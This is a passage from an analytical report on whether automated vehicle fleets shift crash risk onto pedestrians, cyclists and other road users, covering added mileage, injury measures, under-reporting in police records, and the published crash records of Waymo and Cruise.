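This increase affects occupants and pedestrians differently. Suppose 70 of the original 100 deaths were of car occupants and 30 of pedestrians, and both rise in proportion to the total. About 78 occupants and 34 pedestrians now die. Each mile in a car is 20% safer, and occupants face more risk over the year only because they travel further. Pedestrians walk as far as before among 40% more traffic, so each mile on foot is 12% more dangerous, and they get no extra travel in return. Pedestrian deaths per vehicle mile still fall by 20%, so a company that reported only that rate could claim to have made pedestrians safer.

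Pedestrian deaths may rise more slowly than traffic because congestion lowers speeds. The extra miles might also be driven on roads that are safer or more dangerous than average.

Geary and Danks, in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a similar example, in which a 10% lower death rate and 20% more driving raise annual deaths from 30,000 to 32,400. They argue that total deaths matter, not the rate, and that much of the extra driving would come from the independence that companies promise to people who can't drive. Regulators could require automated cars to be much safer than human drivers, or let fleets grow only as their safety improves. Geary and Danks also consider a third option, accepting more deaths, at least for a time, for the sake of that independence, but an authority minimising expected deaths would have to reject it.

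If mileage rises by a fraction g, deaths per mile must fall by more than g / (1 + g) for total deaths to fall. The required fall is about 29% for a 40% rise in mileage and about 6% for a 6% rise. The smaller rise is close to current forecasts. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a 2026 review by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average increase of 5.95%. An increase of that size would cancel more than half the benefit of a car that is 10% safer, but little of the benefit of one that is several times safer.

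The forecasts are open to doubt. Riggs argues in *Reframing the AV–VMT Debate Through Operational Evidence* that most of the underlying studies use simulations or travel surveys from before robotaxis and widespread ride-hailing. Company records can now replace some of the assumptions in those studies, especially about how far robotaxis drive empty.

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86.3 million miles that Waymo cars drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of that distance. For the rest, they were waiting for a request, moving to another area or driving to a pick-up, so only people outside the cars were at risk. The empty share had fallen since the service began, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that it rose from 41.1% to 47.9%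 in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that the company was preparing to expand, so the rise may not last.

### What a robotaxi trip replaces

A ride's effect on safety depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. At recent California rates, a Waymo car drives about 0.9 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, or 1.9 miles in all. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), a Hunter College report put the equivalent figure for New York's human-driven ride-hailing cars at 0.49 empty miles, or 1.49 miles in all. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers, so 1.9 Waymo miles would carry about the same crash risk as 0.61 human-driven miles.

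The table combines these figures for one passenger mile, on the assumption that buses and trains run whether or not the passenger is on board. The last column uses the crash risk of one human-driven mile as its unit.

| What the passenger would have done | Human-driven miles removed | Waymo miles added | Change in crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken a human-driven ride-hailing car | 1.49 | 1.9 | −0.88 |
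| Driven a private car | 1 | 1.9 | −0.39 |
| Used public transport, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 | 1.9 | +0.61 |

If no robotaxi rides replaced ride-hailing, at least 61% of passenger miles would have to replace private driving for total crashes to fall. The exact threshold is uncertain because it is based on crashes of all severities and uses a ride-hailing figure from a different city. But a robotaxi that is much safer per mile can still add crashes if it mostly draws people away from buses.

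Those passengers may also be less safe themselves. In Goodall's figures, a bus passenger's risk of death per mile is about a nineteenth of a car occupant's. Someone who switched from a bus to an automated car with a fifth of the usual car risk would face nearly four times the bus's risk per mile, and would add traffic that endangers others.

Companies and their critics disagree about which trips robotaxis replace. In a 2026 Streetsblog NYC article, *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, Sophia Lebowitz argued that Waymo had not made its cities safer. Road deaths in San Francisco rose from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and injuries rose from 2,896 to 2,907. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, replied that the company reduces crashes when people use its safer service instead of their own cars, and that it compares its record with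 that of average drivers in the same cities. Lebowitz objected that Waymo had offered no proof that people were giving up private driving.

San Francisco's congestion report attributes about half the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing and says it is reasonable to expect something similar from robotaxis. That expectation is inferred from human-driven services rather than from measurements of Waymo's effect.

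The city totals can't settle the dispute because Waymo's share of traffic was too small. It was about 0.03% of non-motorway driving in the Phoenix area in 2023, based on mileage data in the study by Teoh and colleagues. If pedestrian deaths were proportional to mileage, a perfectly safe Waymo fleet of that size would have prevented about 0.03 deaths out of the city's 109. The rise of 29 deaths since 2019 must have had other causes.

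In the San Francisco area, Waymo's share of miles driven in 2024 was about 0.13%. Its share was higher in the city itself, where it concentrated its service. But even if that share had been 5%, preventing every death on those miles would have saved only one or two people a year, and an annual count of 27 deaths can easily vary by five through chance alone. Any deaths caused by extra traffic would have been just as hard to detect.

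Waymo's crash rates per mile don't show how many miles the service adds. Researchers would need to ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, then combine the answers with mileage and crash records. The monthly totals that Abdelhalim used cover trips, passengers and miles, but not the journeys that the trips replaced.

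## How risk moves onto injuries and harms that a death count leaves out

Lebowitz and Perez argued over a few dozen deaths a year, although San Francisco's figures also included nearly 2,900 injuries. Safety comparisons usually start with deaths because they are the best-recorded harm. But an objective that counts only deaths can shift risk onto injuries, or onto people who were never near a crash, without changing the total number of deaths.

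### How well authorities record deaths

Deaths are easy to define, and NHTSA tries to record every one that occurs within 30 days of a crash, but it has to estimate injuries from samples of police reports. In NHTSA's main study of crash costs, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) call the death records a dependable census and say that nothing equivalent exists for injuries.

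The census still omits people who die slowly from crash injuries. It contained 36,355 deaths in 2019, but American death certificates listed a vehicle crash as the underlying cause of another 1,878. Of these people, 437 died in hospices and 300 in nursing homes. Some had survived for years with brain or spinal cord injuries.

British officials have compared police records of road deaths with death registrations. Some of the remaining problems concern how to classify deaths, such as whether a death was a suicide. The Department for Transport's *Linking STATS19 fatalities and ONS death registration data* gives a very tentative estimate of 80 to 200 suicides on the road network in 2021.

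Not every country records deaths this well. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, a study of one road in Pakistan, estimates that police recorded a fifth of the deaths and a tenth of the injuries. Pedestrians and motorcyclists made up a smaller share of casualties in police records than in ambulance and hospital records.

### Measuring injury

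Two braking settings might each lead to ten deaths a year, while one leaves fifty more people with brain damage, an amputated leg or chronic pain. The two settings score the same when the objective is to minimise expected deaths, so choosing between them requires some measure of injury.

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) and 5 (critical) to 6 (beyond treatment). A person's overall grade is usually that of their worst injury. The scale mainly reflects the threat to life, so a shattered ankle may be graded only 2 even if it hurts for decades.

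A killed-or-seriously-injured count adds deaths to injuries above some threshold of severity. In British police statistics, a broken arm or a stay in hospital is enough for an injury to count as serious. The count is easy to understand, but it gives a broken arm the same weight as a death.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure how much healthy life people lose:

DALYs = years of life lost + (disability weight × years lived with the injury)

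A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives for 40 years with an injury weighted at 0.25 loses the equivalent of ten healthy years.

Blincoe and colleagues use a similar measure, the quality-adjusted life year. They estimate the average survivor's loss at each AIS level as a percentage of the loss from a death. If future years count as much as present ones, the estimated loss is 0.35% at level 1, 4% at level 2, 17% at level 3, 23% at level 4 and 55% at level 5.

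The table uses these percentages to compare two updates for a city's automated cars. The casualty numbers are invented, and each death counts as a loss of 40 healthy years, so a level 3 injury counts as a loss of about seven. Update 2 protects occupants better but makes the cars pass closer to cyclists in slow traffic, where a collision is more likely to injure than to kill.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
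|---|---|---|
| Occupant deaths | 7 | 6 |
| Cyclist deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Cyclists surviving a level 3 injury | 20 | 40 |
| Total deaths | 10 | 9 |
| Healthy years lost to deaths | 400 | 360 |
| Healthy years lost to injuries | 140 | 280 |
| Total healthy years lost | 540 | 640 |

Anyone minimising deaths would choose Update 2, which saves one occupant but seriously injures 20 more cyclists and loses 100 more healthy years overall. A rule against raising cyclist deaths would also allow it, because three cyclists die either way. On these weights, six more level 3 injuries or two more level 5 injuries are enough to outweigh one death prevented.

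The weights are open to argument. Some injuries counted as a greater loss than death under the method that Blincoe and colleagues used. They capped these values but acknowledged that some people might fear severe, lasting impairment more than a risk of dying.

An average weight for each injury level can also hide differences between groups. Blincoe and colleagues put the cost of a level 3 injury, including lost quality of life, at $2.5 million for a pedestrian and $1.9 million for a vehicle occupant. A planner that used one average for both would undervalue the pedestrian's injury.

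### How much of the harm is injury

Applying the same percentages to the American casualty estimates for 2019 gives a rough idea of what a death count leaves out. The table converts injuries into the number of deaths that would cause the same loss of health. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists cover everyone hurt in crashes that involved them, including people in vehicles.

| Crashes involving | Deaths | Injuries, as equivalent deaths | Deaths as a share of health loss |
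|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 6,351 | 3,200 | 67% |
| Cyclists | 865 | 1,700 | 34% |
| All crashes | 36,500 | 62,100 | 37% |

Across all crashes, Americans lost about 1.7 times as much health to injuries as to deaths. Deaths account for two-thirds of the health loss in pedestrian crashes but only a third in cyclist crashes, so a death count is more likely to miss a shift of risk onto cyclists than onto pedestrians.

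Measuring health loss instead of deaths would not help every vulnerable road user. On these figures, pedestrian crashes caused 17% of deaths but about 10% of total health loss. An authority that switched measures would have less reason to prioritise pedestrians, because people in vehicles suffer so many non-fatal injuries.

English hospital records also show how many badly hurt cyclists survive. The Department for Transport's *Serious e-scooter casualties* (2023) includes 6,785 cyclists admitted with major injuries between 2020 and mid-2022. Of these, 157 died and 753 had a level 5 injury. The records leave out cyclists who died at the scene and include some who crashed away from a road.

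### Injuries missing from police records

An authority can't include injuries in its objective unless it knows about them. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 4.5 million people were injured in American crashes in 2019 and that police records missed 1.4 million of them. They put the missing share at 34% for severity level 1, 27% for level 2 and 6% for level 3, and assumed that police knew about every injury at levels 4 and 5.

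Much of this relies on a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010. About 30% of the 2,299 crashes in the survey had gone unreported, and most of those unreported crashes caused no injuries. The survey had detailed information only about the respondents' own injuries, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the earlier rates of unreported injury by 1.51 to allow for other people hurt in the same vehicle.

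They do not give separate figures for the share of pedestrian and cyclist injuries that goes unreported. They divided the national injury total among crash types using each type's share of police-reported injuries. If police miss a larger share of injured cyclists than of injured car occupants, the table above understates cyclists' share of the harm.

Studies that link police records to medical ones suggest police do miss more cyclists. The Department for Transport's *Linking police and health data on road collisions* (2025) looked for police records of 762 people whom specialist ambulance crews had treated in south-west England. The 2023 study did the same for trauma patients across England. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* compares police records with hospital and clinic records for people hurt in public traffic areas. The table shows what percentage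 of patients appeared in police records.

| Patients | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Motorcyclists | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west England, ambulance, 2019–22 | 51% | 44% | 55% | 36% |
| England, major trauma, 2020–mid-2022 | not studied | not studied | 56% | 26% |
| Swedish city, hospital and clinic, 2013 | 61% | 59% | 63% | 8% |

*A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* gives a similar figure for Oslo. In 2014 an emergency clinic recorded 1,673 cyclists injured in traffic, while police recorded 125, or 7.5% as many. In the United States, *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* reports that NHTSA's figures are lower than hospital data by about 16% for pedestrian injuries and 37% for cyclist injuries. The detailed comparison is unpublished.

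These linkages make police records look less complete than they are. Researchers in England matched people by details such as age, sex, time and place, so an error in any of these details could hide a true match. Some cyclists had also crashed in parks or on private land, which the police statistics don't cover.

Most of the cyclist gap in England comes from people who fell or hit an object without colliding with anyone else. In the ambulance study, 5% of these cyclists appeared in police records, compared with 59% of cyclists who collided with another party. For car occupants, the figures were 39% and 57%. The trauma data show the same pattern, with police records for 63% of cyclists and 58% of motorcyclists whose crashes involved another party.

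Evidence from other countries is less consistent. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* reports that researchers could link 13% of all hospital-recorded bicycle crashes to police records, but 64% of collisions. In Oslo, however, reporting was low even when a motor vehicle was involved.

If automated cars hit more cyclists, English police records might capture the increase about as well as they would capture a rise in injuries to car occupants. But an automated car could pass so close that a cyclist swerves and falls without being touched. If the car drives on, the crash may look like a simple fall, the kind of crash police are least likely to record.

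### When a shift looks smaller than it is

The change that appears in police records depends on how completely they cover each group:

recorded change = (r₁ × true change in group 1) + (r₂ × true change in group 2)

Here r is the proportion of a group's injuries that police record. If a fleet prevented 100 injuries among car occupants but caused 150 among cyclists, total injuries would rise by 50. At the Swedish reporting rates of 61% and 8%, police would record 61 fewer injured occupants and 12 more injured cyclists, so recorded injuries would fall by 49.

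At the English ambulance study's rates for collisions, 57% and 59%, police would record a rise of about 32, which would be in the right direction but still the wrong size.

Comparing each group with its own past avoids much of this problem. If cyclist injuries double and police continue to record 8% of them, recorded injuries double too. The records then understate the number of extra injuries but not the percentage increase, although small counts make that percentage less certain. The comparison fails if reporting changes at the same time, for example because automated cars' cameras record collisions that human drivers would not have reported.

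Looking only at total road deaths can hide increased harm to one group. In Britain in 2025, total road deaths fell by 4%, while road.cc reports that the number of cyclists killed or seriously injured rose by 14%. Automated cars did not cause the rise, and more cycling or better reporting may explain part of it.

Police also make mistakes about severity. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics background quality report* explains that British severity codes generally aren't based on a medical examination. In the American data that Blincoe and colleagues use for motorcyclists and people outside vehicles, about 26% of those police classed as uninjured had been hurt, and 63% of those in the most serious non-fatal category had only minor or moderate injuries.

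NHTSA uses conversion tables to correct for such errors. Blincoe and colleagues updated the table for many vehicle occupants with crashes from 2017 to 2019. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, they kept a table based on data from 1982 to 1986, because the newer investigations don't cover these groups. The groups onto which risk is most likely to shift therefore have injury estimates based on the oldest data.

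*GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation* (Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) explores linking police reports to ambulance records in Michigan for these three groups. In 2022, the groups together made up 1.2% of people in crashes but 25% of those police recorded as killed or with suspected serious injuries.

### Estimating deaths from crashes

Automated fleets have too few fatal crashes to compare death rates directly, so researchers often estimate expected deaths from crashes that people survived. The simplest method multiplies the number of injuries by the proportion of casualties who usually die. In the American police data that Blincoe and colleagues use, that proportion is about 1.2% overall, but 7.3% for pedestrians and 1.05% for everyone else.

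Applying the overall death rate to all casualties can make an increase in deaths look like a saving. If a fleet prevented 1,000 injuries among vehicle occupants but caused 200 among pedestrians, total casualties would fall by 800. At the overall rate of 1.2%, that would mean about ten fewer deaths. Separate rates for the two groups would give 10.5 deaths prevented among occupants and 14.6 caused among pedestrians, a net increase of about four.

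Injury-risk curves allow for the violence of each crash. A curve gives the probability of death or serious injury at each impact speed or change in speed. It often has the form

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

where v is the speed and researchers choose a and b to fit past crashes. Adding up P for every crash gives the expected number of deaths.

For example, if a is −6 and b is 0.1, with speed in km/h, a pedestrian's probability of death is about 2% at 20 km/h, 12% at 40 and 50% at 60. Because the curve rises so steeply, a small error in the estimated speed can greatly change the expected number of deaths.

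A curve fitted mainly to younger adults will underestimate the danger to older people. If the curve above is right for younger pedestrians but a should be −5 for older ones, an older pedestrian's risk of death at 40 km/h is 27%. A software update that led to 80 collisions with older pedestrians instead of 100 with younger ones, all at 40 km/h, would then raise deaths from 12 to about 22, although the curve would predict a fall to about 10.

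The planners discussed earlier can make a similar mistake when they choose a path. Here, the mistake affects the evidence for approving a fleet and could lead an authority to conclude that the update had saved lives. Fitting separate curves by age and sex would reduce the error, but there is little crash data for some groups.

Missing injury records can bias a curve in the other direction. If cars hit 1,000 cyclists and ten die, the true risk is 1%. If police record all the deaths but only half the collisions, the risk appears to be 2%. Applying that figure to another incomplete police count causes little error, because 2% of 500 is still ten. But applying it to an automated fleet that logs every collision would make the fleet seem to cause twice as many deaths as it does.

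### Blocked ambulances and junctions

Automated cars can cause harm without a collision. When driving software can't interpret a situation, it usually stops the car, which is often safest for the occupants and the people nearby. But a stopped car can delay an ambulance, with consequences that road-death statistics leave out. Koopman lists blocking emergency vehicles, and blocking junctions during power cuts, among the risks that automated cars can impose on others by reducing their own.

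The best-known dispute concerns a pedestrian hit by a vehicle in San Francisco on 14 August 2023. The city's fire department reported that two stationary driverless taxis belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, delayed the ambulance as it tried to leave. The patient later died in hospital. Cruise replied that one of its cars had left promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass the other. Even if the taxis did delay the ambulance, the patient might have died anyway.

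By then the department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. This count of crews' reports did not measure harm to patients or show whether human drivers would have obstructed crews less often over the same distance.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service. It said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed lights that day, but that a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff had caused delays. A count of stopped cars would not measure the effect on patients, because a blocked junction can delay an ambulance several streets away.

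An authority could include such delays in its estimate of expected deaths:

expected deaths = obstructions × share with a time-critical patient × minutes lost × added risk of death per minute

In an invented example, 200 obstructions a year would cause one death a year if one in every 20 delayed a time-critical patient by two minutes and each minute raised that patient's risk of death by five percentage points. At the American average, vehicles are involved in about two deaths over 182 million miles. If a fleet drove that distance each year without a fatal crash, one additional death from delays would cancel half its benefit. The comparison would also have to subtract deaths from obstruction by the human drivers the fleet replaced.

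No official total includes these terms, and most are hard to measure. Ambulance services record when crews arrive, but estimating the harm from a delay also requires knowing the patient's condition and when the crew would have arrived without the obstruction. Leaving the delays out gives them a value of zero, which favours software that stops whenever it is uncertain.

### The case for counting deaths

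Defenders of the death count can point to its reliability. Police officers may disagree about whether an injury is serious, and hospitals may change whom they admit, but neither affects the number of deaths very much. Deaths are also harder to hide than injuries. A company or government that had to meet an injury target could classify more injuries as slight or make them more difficult to report.

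A death count can still be manipulated. According to the Pakistani study, crash numbers are among the few measures used to judge police, which may give officers a reason to record fewer crashes. Deaths were also missing from police records. A death count is hardest to manipulate where doctors and registrars keep a separate record.

Britain has chosen a broader target despite these problems. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026), published on 7 January, aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035, compared with the average for 2022 to 2024. The target for children under 16 is 70%. The department will revise the baseline every year because police forces have changed how they record injury severity.

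The target gives authorities a reason to prevent serious injuries, but it counts each one the same as a death. In 2024, 1,602 people died on British roads and police recorded 27,865 serious injuries, so deaths were 5% of the combined count. Starting from those figures, a 69% fall in serious injuries would achieve a 65% reduction in the combined count even if deaths did not fall at all. A change that caused ten more deaths and prevented eleven broken arms would also count as progress.

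The overall target also does not prevent risk from moving between road users. Children have their own target, but pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists do not. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, cites the 65% target but proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, including how they interact with other road users.

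Counting deaths and injuries at AIS level 3 or above would be a compromise. In the American data, this count would capture about 70% of the health loss from crashes, compared with 37% for deaths alone, and it would leave out the minor injuries that police most often miss. Counting injured cyclists would require hospital data, because English police records included only about a quarter of cyclists with major injuries. The British strategy makes linking police and health records a shared priority for the transport department, the health department and NHS England.

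## What driverless fleet records show for each kind of road user

A fleet's crash record can show directly whether any group of road users is in more danger than before, but only if the operator publishes how far its cars drove as well as how often they crashed. Waymo is the only driverless car operator that publishes both in any detail, and it also lists crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately.

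### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

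The table gives the number of crashes that injured someone. The totals in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The confidence intervals include chance variation in the Waymo counts but not uncertainty in the expected numbers.

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 183 | 1,024 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |
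| With a serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | −95% (−99% to −85%) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% (−97% to −84%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% (−94% to −74%) |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% (−92% to −63%) |

On these figures, every listed group was safer with Waymo's fleet than with human drivers. Even at the unfavourable end of its interval, the pedestrian rate would be 16% of the human drivers' rate. If Waymo's benchmark is sound, this is strong evidence that the fleet has not shifted risk onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

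The reduction varied by crash type, though. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72, but rear-end crashes were only about half as common as expected. The smallest improvement was in head-on crashes that set off an airbag. There were 9 of these, against an expected 13, and chance could easily explain the difference. No crash type on Waymo's list was more common than expected.

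Waymo's reported reductions have changed little as its fleet has grown. After 56.7 million miles, they were 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

However, the totals combine every version of Waymo's software, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo's cars have had about one cyclist injury crash per 30 million miles. An update that doubled the danger to cyclists would add less than one crash over 20 million miles, too few to detect in the totals. The European expert group that Bonnefon chaired wanted no single update to leave any category of road user worse off, but Waymo's record can't show whether an update meets that standard.

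### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, both belong to the human population, but when a Waymo car collides with a human-driven one, only one belongs to Waymo. Counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

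Next, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. If they cover more miles in a dangerous part of a county, it gives human crashes there more weight. Finally, it raises the count of human injury crashes because it assumes police never hear about 32% of them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Without the correction for under-reporting, the expected numbers would be about a third lower, at 63 pedestrian, 44 cyclist and 29 motorcyclist crashes. Waymo's counts would still be below these by 89%, 80% and 73% respectively.

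The adjustment for location matters more. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives human injury-crash rates for whole urban areas, without weighting them towards the streets Waymo uses. The table compares those rates, raised by the same under-reporting correction, with Waymo's benchmarks.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS study, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
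| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high. The IIHS area includes Oakland and surrounding places, whereas Waymo did much of its driving in the dense city, where human drivers crash more often. Waymo's benchmark may well be fairer for those streets, but against the IIHS rate, Waymo would have 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco instead of 90% fewer.

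The same check is possible for each kind of road user. At the police-reported rates in the IIHS study, with no correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 7 crashes with pedestrians, which is well below the human figure even allowing for chance. It also had fewer crashes with cyclists (9) and motorcyclists (8), but chance could explain those differences.

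This comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo. The IIHS rates omit unreported injuries, and only 12% of the human-driven miles used to calculate them were in the San Francisco area, compared with 30% of Waymo's miles. Still, it suggests that the finding for pedestrians would hold under almost any reasonable benchmark, while the size of the gain for cyclists and motorcyclists depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

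### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues did not use Waymo's benchmark, so their study is a partly independent check on Waymo's results. Over the same 50 million miles as in their rear-end comparison, they found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Austin was the only city where Waymo's overall crash rate was higher than the human one, by 3%. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

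The study reports crashes separately by type of road user. The table covers crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, whether or not they caused an injury. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo had fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
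| A cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

Fifty million miles were enough to show that Waymo crashed less often overall, but too few to show whether any of these three groups was safer, because each group's interval includes 1. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, a difference of half a crash. The cyclist data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% below the human rate to more than three times it.

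Teoh and colleagues also judged who contributed most to each crash, using reports from every operator and including cars with a safety driver. The automated car was the likely or possible main contributor in 6 of 20 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people on devices such as scooters, compared with 17 of 139 other crashes. The 6 included 3 of the 5 crashes with cyclists. These proportions suggest that the software's mistakes account for a larger share of crashes with vulnerable road users than of those with other vehicles. They don't show that anyone's risk rose, because both kinds of crash may have become rarer.

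### Whose injuries the records count

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury that anyone suffered. It says it chose this measure to avoid focusing on the people in its own cars. But the federal crash form also gives only the worst injury, not how many people suffered one or which vehicle they were in. A crash that bruises a Waymo passenger therefore has the same injury entry as one that bruises the other driver.

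Driverless cars often carry nobody, so collisions between vehicles can injure fewer people. This matters less for pedestrians and cyclists, who are usually the ones hurt in a crash with a car. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes from all operators. Someone was injured in 35 of the 80 crashes in which the automated car had passengers, but in only 12 of the 87 in which it was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

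If every driverless car had carried passengers, and had injured people as often as the occupied ones did, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes. That would raise Waymo's 183 injury crashes to about 285, still 72% below its benchmark. The estimate is rough because cars with passengers may take different routes at different times. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury is a real benefit, unless the empty cars add traffic.

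Liability insurance claims, which come from people who hold the insured party responsible for their loss, are another measure of harm to others. Waymo says a study covering about 25 million miles found that its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. The small gap suggests that newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage on this measure. But liability claims against Waymo leave out injuries that people blame on another driver, even if an automated car's unexpected stop helped to cause them.

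Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo car from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one. The review, which relied on Waymo's own reports, found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they nearly always did so by being too cautious.

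Some of the worst injuries happen in crashes with several impacts. In 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck the rider, who died. The crash is in Waymo's record because the motorcycle hit its car. But a crash count cannot show how much the Waymo car's movements, the motorcyclist's riding and the second driver each contributed to the danger.

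A Waymo car can also appear in the record of a serious crash that it did little or nothing to cause. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, knocking the bicycle into the front of a stationary Waymo car, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles that month, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and ran into a Waymo car. The pedestrian was seriously injured and two Waymo passengers reported lesser injuries, but a count that classifies each crash by its worst injury would record only one serious crash.

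Human-driven cars also get caught up in other people's crashes, and the police data behind the benchmark include those crashes, so counting them for Waymo does not make the comparison unfair. But because they are counted, the number of crashes involving a Waymo car and a cyclist is not the same as the number of cyclists that Waymo cars hit.

The opposite problem is that Waymo's safety comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, even when the car contributes to them. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not qualified to drive on freeways. According to Understanding AI, it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but an SUV driver trying to go round it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.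 Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain. Waymo did report the crash to the federal government.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have left out this crash anyway. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in their study areas happened on interstates and freeways. A fleet that is safe for pedestrians in a city could still endanger motorcyclists or roadside workers on a freeway, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to make a comparison.

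The pedestrian category also combines children and adults. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that the child had minor injuries and that NHTSA opened an investigation. The whole record contains only seven pedestrian injury crashes, too few for any statistical test to show whether children benefited as much as adults.

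### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's record doesn't show how other companies' cars behave. The clearest warning is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Teoh and colleagues say that the dragging probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with the company over its failure to report the crash fully.

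Pulling over after a collision normally makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers the people behind it. In this case, the software had not recognised that a pedestrian was under the car, and pulling over greatly increased the danger to her. A count of deaths would miss this harm because she survived. A count of injury crashes would include one pedestrian crash, started by a human driver, whether or not the robotaxi had then moved.

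The incomplete report is a separate problem, because researchers who study driverless crashes depend largely on what the operators write. Cruise's report omitted the most important detail of this crash, and the company had a strong interest in leaving it out.

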